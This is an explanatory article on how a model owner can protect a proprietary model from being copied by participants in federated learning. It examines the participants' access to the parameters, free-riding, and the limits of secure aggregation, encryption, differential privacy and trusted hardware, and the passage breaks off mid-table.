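# Protecting a proprietary model from theft by participants in federated learning

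## Federated learning and the model that participants share

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with several separate holders. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back only the resulting changes, which a central server merges into one model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term at Google, with phones in mind. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since adopted the method. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) explains that the total number of patients may be large, but their records are spread across many health systems, and cost, privacy and regulation make them hard to combine.

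In federated learning, the model is sent to the participants so that their data can stay where it is. Ordinarily, every participant receives the whole model, and receives it again each time it improves. This hardly matters if the model is public, but if it is a company's product or the joint property of several companies, training it means giving it to outsiders, some of whom may be competitors.

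Federated learning usually involves three roles. The model owner is the party or group of parties with rights in the model. A participant, which many papers call a client, is an organisation that trains the model on its own data. The aggregator is the server that combines the participants' work and sends back the result, called the global model. One organisation can fill more than one role. An owner often runs the aggregator, and in some federations the participants are the owners.

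### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. Before training starts, someone, usually the owner, fixes the architecture, meaning the model's layers, their sizes and how they connect. The aggregator then sets the starting values $w_0$ of the parameters, the numbers that training will adjust. These values can be random or come from earlier training. Round $t$ goes as follows.

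1. The aggregator chooses which participants will take part and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$. It also sends a training program, as Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, note in their description of a typical round.
2. Each participant $k$ splits its records into small batches. For each batch $b$ it works out how the error $\ell$ would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. A participant may go through its data several times before it stops.
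3. Each participant returns its adjusted parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, to the aggregator.
4. The aggregator takes a weighted average, in which $n_k$ is the number of records participant $k$ trained on and $n$ is the total across all $K$ participants:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The average is the new global model, and the next round begins by sending it out.

In NVIDIA's *Training Federated AI Models to Predict Protein Properties*, three sites with 1,844, 2,921 and 2,151 protein sequences trained a model to predict where in the cell a protein ends up. Weighted by number of sequences, the sites' models count for about 27%, 42% and 31% of the average. Models that the sites trained alone reached an average accuracy of 78.8%, and federated averaging raised it to 81.7%. The sites achieved this modest gain without seeing each other's sequences.

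Averaging two neural networks often produces nothing useful. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each network on its own 600 examples, and averaged them. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this effect by starting every participant from the same $w_t$ in each round. An owner therefore cannot protect its model by simply giving each participant a different, unrelated one, because averaging the results would not produce a useful model.

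McMahan and colleagues also wanted to reduce communication. Having participants do more training between exchanges cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with averaging after every step. With fewer rounds, the server sends out fewer copies of the model, although a single copy is enough for a participant to steal it.

The owner loses control of the model in step 2, because the participant's machine needs all the parameters to calculate the shift, and in the ordinary scheme it has them in readable form. This white-box access lets the participant copy the file, run it offline for as long as they like, or carry on training it for a different purpose. A clinic that uploads a scan to a website and gets back a diagnosis has only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and see outputs while the parameters stay on the provider's server. To get a model of its own, the clinic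 would have to build a substitute from the outputs.

### Institutions, phones and the way the data divides

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device federations, whose members are devices such as phones or sensors, from cross-silo federations, whose members are organisations. A cross-device federation may draw on as many as ten billion devices. It typically picks between 50 and 5,000 of them for each round, and a device will probably take part only once in a given task. The server does not address devices individually. A cross-silo federation typically has between 2 and 100 members. Each has a name, is almost always available and may take part in every round.

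When the participants are known organisations, such as ten hospitals, the model's owner can have them sign a contract and can sue them. But each hospital may receive every version of the model on machines it administers, and has staff with the skills to exploit it. When the participants are millions of anonymous phones, the owner has no identifiable party to hold to a contract, and the finished model usually ends up on the phones anyway because people use it there. The protections that matter for a proprietary model are mostly those for organisations.

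How the data is divided also affects how much of the model each participant receives. Ten hospitals that each hold scans of their own patients have the same kind of record about different people. This split by records is called horizontal federated learning, and federated averaging assumes it. Avent and colleagues describe a bank and a retailer in the same city that have many customers in common but know different things about them. This split by features is called vertical federated learning. Neither company has all the inputs needed to train the whole model, so they exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of parameters. A participant in such a federation may never receive the complete model. Split learning deliberately creates a similar situation, even when the data is split by records, by dividing the network between participant and server.

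### Lilly TuneLab: one owner, many partners

In September 2025 the drug company Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, a platform that lets small biotechnology companies use models Lilly trained on its own laboratory results. The models predict properties of a candidate drug, such as how the body will process it and whether it is likely to be safe. According to Eli Lilly's *Lilly launches TuneLab platform to give biotechnology companies access* (2025), the data behind the first release covers hundreds of thousands of molecules and cost over $1 billion to obtain.

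The selected partners pay no fee but contribute training on their own data. According to Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch*, each partner trains the model on its own results and sends back the update, and Lilly combines the updates and sends the improved version to everyone. The service began with 18 models. Buntz (2025) reported in Drug Discovery & Development that about a dozen startups had joined at launch, and by June 2026 Bio-IT World put the number of partners at over 75.

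Lilly supplies the models and most of their value, and a growing number of other drug developers train them. It is harder to establish whether those partners can read the parameters. At launch, by Buntz's account, Lilly said that the biotechs ran its models on their own infrastructure, through software from Rhino Federated Computing that uses NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source toolkit for federated learning. A partner can read parameters on its own machines unless something there prevents it. Tamarind Bio, which hosts molecular design tools, now runs the part of TuneLab 2.0 in which members use the models, each in a private area of the hosted service, while Rhino still operates the federated training. Hosting can limit members to black-box access when they use the models, but neither Lilly nor Tamarind states in its announcement whether a partner can open the parameter files during training. Training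 and use need to be assessed separately, because hiding the parameters in one does not hide them in the other.

### The OpenFold3 federation: participants as owners

In the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, several drug companies start with a public model rather than a secret one, improve it together and keep the result.

The public model is OpenFold3, an academic reproduction of AlphaFold3, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein together with a molecule bound to it. Such models learn mostly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 structures. Only about 10,600 of those contain an approved or investigational drug, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* by Apheris, the Berlin firm that runs the federation. Drug companies have thousands more that they will not publish. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson were the project's founding members,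 and Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October 2025, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025).

Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes a federated training run in which each company used 16 NVIDIA H100 processors, 80 in all, for close to a month. After every ten training steps, each company sent out an update of roughly 2 GB, and none could continue until the slowest had finished. If one company needed an extra 24 seconds per round, 100 rounds would take every company 40 minutes longer.

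The companies trained the model on 20,167 private structures. Apheris reports that, on 1,056 others held back for testing, the share of high-quality predictions of the contact surface between protein and molecule rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share of correctly placed drug molecules rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The test structures came from the same five companies, so the figures show how well the model does on the problems those companies work on, which are the ones that matter to them, but may overstate how well it does on others.

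Members who take part in a project receive the resulting model and, under the network's contracts, own its parameters. The network now has nine members. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have begun a second project, AISB Bind, to predict how tightly a molecule binds to its target. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* quotes a Nature report, from when the consortium was forming, that the consortium had no plans to make its model available beyond member companies.

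Every participant is supposed to end up with the parameters, so all of them have white-box access by design. One of them could pass the model on or use it outside the agreed terms, and a leak at any one company exposes what the other four contributed. TuneLab's owner might in principle solve its problem by never letting partners read the parameters, but companies that have agreed to share a model cannot do that without giving up the access they joined to get.

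### What a proprietary model consists of

A model has several parts, and an owner may have reason to protect only some of them from theft. When the OpenFold Consortium opened up OpenFold3 for others to retrain, it released the parameters, training code, code for running the model, training data and evaluation scripts as separate items.

The parameters are usually the most valuable part of a model because training produces them. A thief who has both the architecture and the parameters has a working product and needs neither the training data nor the computing time. The OpenFold3 federation nearly isolates the value of the parameters. R&D World notes that its architecture is public under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may download it and build on it. Only the five companies have the new parameter values, which account for the rise from 28.9% to 46.8%.

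An unpublished architecture can also be worth protecting. Its owner has often tried many designs that failed before finding one that worked, and a competitor who learns the architecture can skip that search and train on its own data. Indirect evidence of how much method can matter comes from Callaway (2026), which reported on a proprietary drug-discovery model from Isomorphic Labs. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the rival model Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential to the model's reported performance, because Corso's own team was still finding large improvements with public data. If Corso is right, much of the model's advantage lies in its architecture and training technique. However, this is a competitor's guess from outside the company, and it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the architecture alone.

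Training code and settings, the easiest part to overlook, include the learning rate, the order and preparation of the data, and in a federation the number of steps between averages. The OpenFold3 team did its best to replicate AlphaFold3 from a published description, but some differences remained, partly because nobody had specified certain technical settings, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Apheris had to run preliminary experiments before it settled on averaging every ten steps. Someone who steals only the parameters does not get this knowledge and may struggle to produce the next version. But the training program that the aggregator sends out in step 1 has to contain much of this knowledge.

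### An example: ten hospitals and a scan-reading model

Real federations publish little about their defences, so a made-up case is useful for comparing protections. Suppose a firm sells software that reads medical scans, and recruits ten hospitals to train the model further so that it can handle more kinds of patient and scanner. The case is plausible, since the National Cancer Institute's *Federated Learning* (2026) describes a network in which four US cancer centres are to combine small sets of add-on parameters that each has trained locally.

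The firm owns the model and runs the aggregator. All ten hospitals keep their own scans and take part in every round of ordinary federated averaging. The model has 25 million parameters at four bytes each, so its file is about 100 MB, small enough to attach to some emails. NVIDIA lists OpenFold3 at 368 million parameters, about fifteen times as many.

Training lasts 50 rounds. At the start of each round, the firm sends the full model to ten hospitals, so by the end it has sent 500 complete copies, or about 50 GB. The ten copies in each round are identical, and later versions are worth more than earlier ones. The last version sent lacks only the final round of training, and any hospital can make up part of that difference by training it a little longer on its own scans. If the hospitals will also use the finished model on their own machines, the firm sends ten more copies.

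The firm cannot check what hospitals do with the copies of the model they receive. A hospital that deletes each version after use returns the same kind of update as one that saves all 50, so the firm cannot tell them apart at the aggregator. If the model later turns up in a competitor's product, all ten hospitals will be suspects because they received the same file.

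## Listing what each participant could copy

Other people besides the hospitals can reach the file, so they would be suspects too. To find them all, the owner can list what each party holds in readable form at each stage, from setup to everyday use. An encrypted file is unreadable without the key, but if a participant's machine decrypts it for training, the parameters are readable in memory while the training runs and belong on the list.

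### Participants

Participants learn a good deal about the model before they receive any parameters. In OpenFL, an open-source toolkit, users describe each project in a configuration file called the plan. According to OpenFL's *Federated Learning using GaNDLF*, the plan defines the participants, the connections, the model, the data and the training settings, and is accompanied by Python code that defines the model and loads the data. The owner can't easily withhold this code, because participants have good reason to read it. Parvanov and Shah, writing for Intel, expect data owners to review whatever will run on their records and to check that the script won't send the records elsewhere. A hospital that reviews the code carefully will also see the model's design in detail.

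Participants receive the model's parameters once training starts. According to *FedRight* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), a malicious participant generally has the global model's parameters, the loss function that training is meant to reduce, the learning rate and the rule for combining updates. It does not have the other participants' data.

Participants can receive more models during evaluation. *Cross Site Model Evaluation / Federated Evaluation*, from the NVIDIA FLARE (NVFlare) toolkit, describes a workflow in which every site receives the global model and the models trained by the other sites, then tests them on its own data. With ten hospitals, each would receive nine extra complete models, each adapted to one hospital's patients. NVFlare also offers peer-to-peer workflows, in which participants communicate directly and the central server only monitors whether the job is running. An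 owner who counted only the copies its own server sent would miss those that participants sent each other.

### Administrators and the aggregator

Someone other than the person running the training could steal the model at a participant. Parvanov and Shah warn that a dishonest participant could take the model from unencrypted memory or from files the training program writes. Any process with high privileges can also access that memory, as can the operating system, the software that runs virtual machines and a cloud provider's administrators. A nightly backup of the training folder may keep a copy of the model long after the researchers have deleted theirs.

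The owner usually has little say over any of this. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on federations of organisations for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*. One, from a healthcare platform, said some hospital IT departments flatly refused to let the project have administrator access. This is sensible security for the hospital, but it prevents the owner from inspecting the machines that hold its model.

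The aggregator holds every version of the global model and, in the ordinary scheme, every participant's individual update. If the owner runs the aggregator, this adds nobody to the inventory. However, in the deployments Kuo and colleagues heard about, the coordinator was usually the participant leading the consortium, and platform companies sometimes did part of the job. In those cases, the owner has to list the coordinator separately, with more access than any ordinary participant.

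### Someone listening on the network

Toolkits normally encrypt the connection between participant and aggregator. OpenFL does so by default with mutual TLS, which also makes both ends prove their identity. But its tutorial shows how to simplify the setup by switching TLS off with one line in the plan, so an owner should check that nobody has left it off.

What could an eavesdropper get from a connection it can read? Maity and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks*, studied someone who intercepts one participant's uploads. They measured the protection of the model as the expected squared distance between the participant's parameters $w_t^k$ and the eavesdropper's estimate $\hat{w}_t$:

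$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert w_t^k - \hat{w}_t \rVert^2\right]$$

A protection value of zero means that the eavesdropper has an exact copy of the model. If the participant uploads its full set of parameters, as in federated averaging, protection falls to zero even when interceptions rarely succeed, because a single success late in training yields a nearly finished model. In some other algorithms, the participant uploads only the change that its training made to the parameters it received, $\xi_t = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The eavesdropper then lacks $w_t$, which also contains the other participants' work, so its copy retains some error even if it intercepts every upload.

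To test this, Maity and Chakrabarti had eight participants train a small image classifier for 30 rounds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The eavesdropper caught about half of one participant's uploads, which were differences. That participant's own model reached 55% to 63% accuracy, while an eavesdropper who started with all parameters at zero got about 10%, no better than guessing. Catching every upload raised this only to about 13%. The eavesdropper reached 20% to 30% when it started with the participant's model from the participant's first round.

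Some federations start from a public model. Someone who knew the averaging weights and recorded every participant's differences could add the weighted differences to the public parameters round by round and reconstruct the global model exactly. The experiment doesn't cover this case because its eavesdropper listened to only one participant. It also doesn't cover traffic from the aggregator to the participants, which contains all of $w_t$.

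An authorised participant, by contrast, receives $w_t$ openly at the start of each round and doesn't have to estimate it. TLS protects the file only until it reaches the participant's machine, and sending differences back doesn't hide the model from a participant who already has it. Both measures are worth taking, but an owner can't tell from the phrase "protects the model in transit" whether a participant can keep a copy.

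### How a parameter file reveals the architecture

A leaked file may reach someone who never took part, such as a competitor who buys it from a hospital employee. Chen and colleagues assume that this recipient generally has only the parameters. To run the model, the recipient also needs the architecture, which a participant can read in the code but the recipient may have to reverse-engineer.

A participant can learn a lot about the model's structure from the file itself. The file typically stores the parameters of each layer as a tensor, a block of numbers with fixed dimensions, under a name such as "conv1.weight". In an image model, a tensor with the shape 64×3×7×7 means the layer has 64 filters, each covering a patch of 7×7 pixels over three channels, such as red, green and blue. Multiplying the dimensions gives the number of parameters, 9,408. If the last layer has a tensor of 5×2,048,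 the model turns 2,048 internal values into five scores, perhaps one for each of five diagnoses.

Someone who found an initial 64×3×7×7 layer and a final layer with 2,048 inputs in a 100 MB file would probably try ResNet-50 first. This widely published image network has both shapes and about 25.6 million parameters. Renaming the tensors would not help the owner much, because their shapes would stay the same.

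Parameter shapes do not show how far a filter moves between patches, which function the network applies after each layer, or where a connection skips over several layers, since none of these needs parameters of its own. The recipient can often work out these details by trial and error, because a wrong guess will usually produce nonsense on a few test scans. This is easy for a standard design and much harder for an original one. Some file formats, such as ONNX, store the sequence of calculations together with the parameters, so the recipient doesn't have to guess.

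Hiding the architecture from participants is therefore difficult in ordinary federated learning, and hiding it from later recipients works only partly. An owner whose main asset is an unusual design should treat it as disclosed as soon as participants receive the code.

### What stays hidden

The owner does not share the data it used before the federation began, and the participants do not share theirs, which makes the data harder, though not impossible, to get. *Privacy attacks in federated learning* (2024), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, describes attacks that extract information about training data from the updates and from the finished model.

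Participants also do not receive the reasons for the design. They can see that the learning rate is 0.001, but not which values the firm tried and rejected, why it chose 7×7 filters, or how it cleaned its original scans.

### What a copy is good for

A thief does not have to wait for the end of training, because every version the aggregator sends out is a complete, working model. The first few copies are nearly worthless if training started from random parameters, but in the ten-hospital example, the firm sends out its commercial product in round 1. A hospital could drop out after that round and keep everything the firm had built before the federation began.

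The simplest use of a copy is to run it, for instance to keep reading scans after a licence has expired. It can also be sold. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes thieves who pose as customers, then rebrand and resell what they obtained. The holder can also fine-tune the copy, training it further on other data, to adapt it to another kind of scan. This changes the parameters and may also weaken marks that the owner has embedded.

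A participant with a copy of the model can also use it to train another one, by running a large number of unlabelled scans through the copy, recording the outputs, and training a smaller network to reproduce them. The new network can have a different architecture and share no parameters with the original, so comparing the two files would show no match. Customers with only black-box access can try this too, but their queries go through the owner's service, where the owner can charge for them, limit them and detect unusual volumes. A participant with its own copy can run millions of queries on its own machine without the owner knowing.

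The copy can also help someone attack the owner's product. *FedSlice*, which proposes giving each participant only part of a model, tests adversarial inputs, meaning inputs with small changes meant to make a model answer wrongly. Attackers who prepared them using the whole model fooled the original more than 99% of the time, compared with 11.66% for attackers who had only a part. Such attacks on software that reads medical scans are a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

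### Participants who take the model without contributing

A free-rider gets the model without doing the training. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists lack of data, privacy concerns and insufficient computing resources as reasons for free-riding, and notes that free-riders can return unchanged or random parameters.

 

A more convincing fake repeats the model's last movement. If a parameter went from 0.50 to 0.52 in the previous round, the free-rider returns 0.54. It does the same for every parameter:

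$$w^{\text{fake}} = w_t + (w_t - w_{t-1})$$

This takes one subtraction and one addition per parameter, and the result looks like continued progress. Two free-riders who both did this would return identical files, so a careful one adds a little random noise.

Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, built a detector for participants who train honestly at first and stop later. For each parameter in the second-to-last layer, participants report the number of training steps in which that parameter moved more than the layer's average. Real training produces a range of counts, while a fake update made in a single jump typically produces only zeros and the maximum. The aggregator has both of the global models that a free-rider would subtract to make the fake, so it can compute the fake's pattern. It then looks for participants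 whose reports resemble that pattern or differ sharply from everyone else's.

Nakamura tested this with ten participants, one of whom stopped training from the third round on. The tests covered 40 settings, which combined four datasets, two ways of dividing the data and five kinds of fake. Nakamura measured detection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses free-riders or accuses honest participants. The mean score was at least 0.90 in 39 settings and 0.861 in the other, where an honest participant happened to resemble the fake in one of five runs. An earlier method that only compared participants with each other scored 0 on CIFAR-10 against the repeated-movement fake when the participants' data differed.

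These are good results, but the aggregator has to see each participant's update to get them. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) instead requires secure aggregation to hide individual updates, because exposing them is often illegal in regulated settings. A federation of hospitals may therefore be unable to use Nakamura's detector without changes. In *FedIPR*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2021) suggest another sign, the absence of a watermark that each honest participant would have trained into the model.

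It is also unclear how often organisations would free-ride. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation* assumes that even selfish participants train honestly, since that gives them the best model, but Nakamura points out that budgets, priorities and rivalries change during a long project. Small participants are probably more tempted, because a hospital with 1% of the scans barely affects the average and so loses almost nothing by skipping the work. Kuo and colleagues found that federations mostly avoid the problem by admitting organisations of similar size, asking for roughly equal contributions and giving everyone the final model. Participants and platforms were not actively using methods that score contributions.

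Catching free-riders helps only a little against theft. If the firm expels a hospital in round 3, the hospital gets no more versions of the model but keeps the three it has received. A hospital that trains diligently for all 50 rounds will pass any test of its contribution, even if it saves every version.

### Whether participants have stolen models

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a participant stealing a model from a real federation. The evidence that it could happen comes from laboratory experiments and from threat models, which set out what an attacker could access. The practitioners whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed all worked under legal contracts, which covered matters such as model access, use and penalties for violations. Such contracts may have deterred theft. But copying leaves no trace at the aggregator, and a company that discovered a theft might prefer to settle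 it quietly, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how often theft happens. An owner can't reliably estimate the probability of theft, but it can work out which participants would be able to commit it.

### The inventory for ten hospitals

The table applies this to the scan-reading model, assuming 50 rounds of ordinary federated averaging, an aggregator run by the firm, and no special protection. If the firm added cross-site evaluation, each hospital would also hold the other nine hospitals' models.

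| Party | Parameters it can read | Architecture and training settings | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital | All 50 versions sent for training, plus the final one if it will use the model | All, from the code and the plan | The firm's original data, other hospitals' scans, the reasons for the design |
| A hospital's system administrators and any cloud host | The same versions, from memory, files or backups | The same | The same |
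| The firm, as owner and aggregator | Every version, plus 500 updates from the hospitals | All; the firm wrote them | The hospitals' scans |
| Eavesdropper, with TLS on | None | None | Everything except the size and timing of messages |
| Eavesdropper, with TLS off | Every global version or hospital's model it intercepts | Partly from tensor shapes; all if it also intercepts the code | Scans, the reasons for the design |
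| Later recipient of one leaked file | One version | Partly, from tensor names and shapes | Training code and settings, other versions, all scans |

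## Checking what data-privacy protections leave exposed

In the inventory, each hospital could read all 50 versions of the scan-reading model. A real federation of hospitals would probably add tools that keep patients' records private, such as secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption or differential privacy, but these may not stop a hospital from keeping the model. To check, the owner can follow the parameters through one round with each tool in place and see who can read the global model at the end.

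### Data privacy and model confidentiality

Data privacy limits what anyone can learn about the training records, while model confidentiality limits who can read the model. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit sorts privacy tools into those that provide input privacy, by hiding participants' updates during training, and those that provide output privacy, by stopping the finished model from revealing its training data. Both kinds protect data. A supplier who tells an owner that "the model is protected" may mean only that it has output privacy, which does not limit who can read the model.

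Researchers have concentrated on the aggregator because it sees individual updates, which participants do not, as *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2024) points out. *The future of digital health with federated learning* (Rieke, Hancox and colleagues, 2020) describes sending hospitals only aggregated parameters as a privacy advantage, but those parameters are what the model's owner needs to protect. The same paper warns that, in practice, nobody can enforce the recall of medical data once others have had access to it. Federated learning avoids that problem by sending the model to participants instead, which leaves the owner unable to enforce the model's recall.

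### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard model in which certain parameters change only if the user has typed a certain word, so anyone who reads the update can tell which of these words the user has typed. But the aggregator needs only the sum of the updates, and the secure aggregation protocol shows it only that sum.

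Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, have trained on equal numbers of scans, and their updates are 4, 7 and 1. (A real update has millions of numbers, and the protocol treats each one the same way.) The hospitals count modulo 100, so 99 is followed by 0. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B pick 30, A and C pick 58, and B and C pick 12.

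- A sends 4 + 30 + 58 = 92.
- B sends 7 − 30 + 12 = −11, which is 89 modulo 100.
- C sends 1 − 58 − 12 = −69, which is 31 modulo 100.

The aggregator adds 92, 89 and 31 to get 212, which is 12 modulo 100, the correct sum. The masks have cancelled because each went in once with a plus and once with a minus. The 92 on its own tells the aggregator nothing about A's update, since with random masks A was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99. In the notation of Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, participant $u$ has the update $x_u$, shares the mask $s_{u,v}$ with participant $v$, and sends

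$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod{R}$$

The aggregator then divides 12 by three and sends the average, 4, to all three hospitals for the next round. B's update of 7 stays hidden from the aggregator, but every hospital has the new global model.

Both papers require that users "learn nothing" from the protocol, but this requirement covers only the calculation of the sum and doesn't prevent participants from receiving the model. In the 2017 paper's account of federated learning, the server then deploys the new model to users' devices. Yang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Achieving Secure Model Training and Secure Aggregation*, found that almost no secure aggregation scheme tries to keep the global model from participants.

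Much of the protocol's complexity comes from participants that drop out. If C's connection failed before it sent its 31, the aggregator would get 92 + 89 = 181, or 81, instead of 11. The extra 70 comes from the two masks that C would have cancelled. Participants therefore hold shares of each other's secrets, and enough of them can help the aggregator remove the 70. But if C was only slow and its 31 arrived later, the aggregator could add the 70 and get 101, or 1, which is C's private update. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues have each participant add a second mask of its own, and the others will help remove either kind of mask for C, but never both.

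Sending the average to participants also weakens the privacy of their data. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) notes that, with any secure sum, an aggregator that colludes with all but one participant can work out the remaining participant's update. When everyone receives the exact average, the colluding participants can do this without the aggregator. For example, if A, B and C submit updates of 4, 7 and 1, each receives the average, 4. A and C can multiply it by three to get the sum, 12, then subtract their own 4 and 1 to find B's 7.

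### Encrypting updates for aggregation

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data without decrypting it. If three hospitals encrypt updates of 4, 7 and 1, the aggregator can add the encrypted updates to get an encrypted 12. Who can then read the model depends on who has the decryption key.

In many systems, the participants hold the private key. In IBM's product documentation, *Applying homomorphic encryption for security and privacy* describes an aggregator that combines encrypted updates without the key and returns an encrypted model, which the participants decrypt to continue training. NVIDIA likewise added homomorphic encryption to its Clara Train software by giving hospitals extra keys, because the existing encrypted connections still let the server see raw updates. This arrangement makes sense if the aim is data privacy, because hospitals must keep the key from the aggregator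 to stop it reading their updates, and they need readable parameters for ordinary training.

This result is perverse for the firm with the scan-reading model, because all ten hospitals can read each new version, but the firm, which owns the model and runs the aggregator, can't read it until a hospital decrypts it.

A shared key has weaknesses even for data privacy. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (Costa, Correia and colleagues, 2026) warns that a participant who intercepts another's traffic could decrypt that participant's update. The aggregator could also get the key by colluding with one participant or, as *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) points out, by creating a fake participant.

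Designers have responded by dividing the key or moving it. In the threshold schemes that *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) describes, each participant has a piece of the key and all must cooperate to decrypt. No participant can decrypt another's update alone, but together they decrypt the combined update in every round. *SenseCrypt* (2025) instead gives the key to a trusted third party, which decrypts the global model and distributes it to the participants. Both changes improve data privacy, but the participants still get the model.

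Keeping the decryption key from participants would protect the model only if they could train on encrypted parameters, which is far more demanding than adding up encrypted updates. Otherwise the owner has to decrypt the model before sending it out. Yang and colleagues describe two schemes in which only the server can decrypt, but these schemes protect only the final model and send all the intermediate ones in readable form. Each participant could still keep a model that lacks only the last round of training. An owner who hears that a system uses homomorphic encryption should therefore ask whether participants have readable parameters while they train.

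### Differential privacy

Masks and encryption hide the individual updates, but the combined model can still reveal something about the data. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on this. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

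$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ gives stronger privacy. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta$ is negligible, and training without a certain patient's scan has a 1% chance of producing a model in $S$. Training with the scan then has at most about a 2.7% chance, so someone who studies the model gets only weak evidence of whether the scan was in the training data. A stricter version lets $D$ and $D'$ differ in all of one participant's records. Designers usually meet the definition by capping the size of each contribution and adding random noise. In the example, the average of 4 might become 4.3, which all three hospitals would receive.

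The definition limits how much the output can depend on the data, but not who receives the output or how often they copy it.

Suppose the firm ignores the hospitals' scans and sends them its original commercial model. The output is the same for every $D$ and $D'$, so the procedure satisfies the definition of differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0$, the strongest guarantee possible, even though the firm has given away its whole product.

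If a hospital copies a differentially private model $w = \mathcal{M}(D)$, the output becomes the pair $(w, w)$. For any set $T$ of pairs, let $S$ be the set of models $w$ for which $(w, w)$ is in $T$. The pair is in $T$ exactly when $w$ is in $S$, so the inequality holds for the pair with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The same argument applies to any number of copies. Patients need this property because a guarantee that lapsed whenever someone copied the model would be of little use to them.

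The noise can make a stolen copy less accurate, but it does the same to the owner's copy if both use the same model, and a noisy model can still be worth stealing. Yang and colleagues tested a method designed to match the accuracy of noise added centrally. At $\varepsilon = 1$, they measured an accuracy loss of less than 6% compared with ordinary federated averaging. Other methods they tested lost up to 20%.

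Centrally added noise limits what the global model reveals about the training data, but participants still receive the model in readable form. The terminology can therefore mislead when Liu and colleagues, in a table comparing methods, list "global model" as what this noise protects.

### Trusted hardware at the aggregator

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed to keep the computer's operator from reading what is inside. In the typical design that Liu and colleagues describe, participants send encrypted models to the aggregator's machine, where the TEE decrypts and combines them. The TEE then passes the result to the ordinary part of the machine, which distributes it to all participants. The hardware can also provide signed evidence, called attestation, of which code the TEE is running, so a hospital can check that the code releases only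 the average.

This hides the hospitals' updates from the firm's administrators. Like TLS, it doesn't hide the model from the hospitals, because their own machines hold the file in ordinary memory once it arrives. Protecting it there would require a TEE at each hospital. The phrase "training with confidential computing" in a brochure may refer to either arrangement, so the owner needs to know which machines have TEE hardware.

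### Data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, which is information about identifiable people. According to *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Scheibner, Raisaro and colleagues, 2021), model updates can potentially count as personal data because an attacker may be able to infer from them whether a particular person's records were in the training set. If the same were true of the finished model, a hospital that resold it might break data-protection law. But the law would protect the patients, and it would apply in the same way if the hospital owned the model.

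This accidental protection also weakens as privacy tools improve. Parameters that nobody can use to identify a patient are not personal data, so the GDPR doesn't restrict copying them. Scheibner and colleagues argue that homomorphic encryption with a divided key can make shared data anonymous in the legal sense, so that institutions need fewer contracts written for each project. That may well speed up medical research, but a model owner should be careful about dropping such a contract, because it may be the only thing that forbids a hospital from reusing the model.

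### What each protection hides

The table assumes that participants train in the ordinary way, on readable parameters.

| Protection | What it hides or limits | From whom | Does a participant still get the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted transport (TLS) | Everything in transit | Eavesdroppers | Yes |
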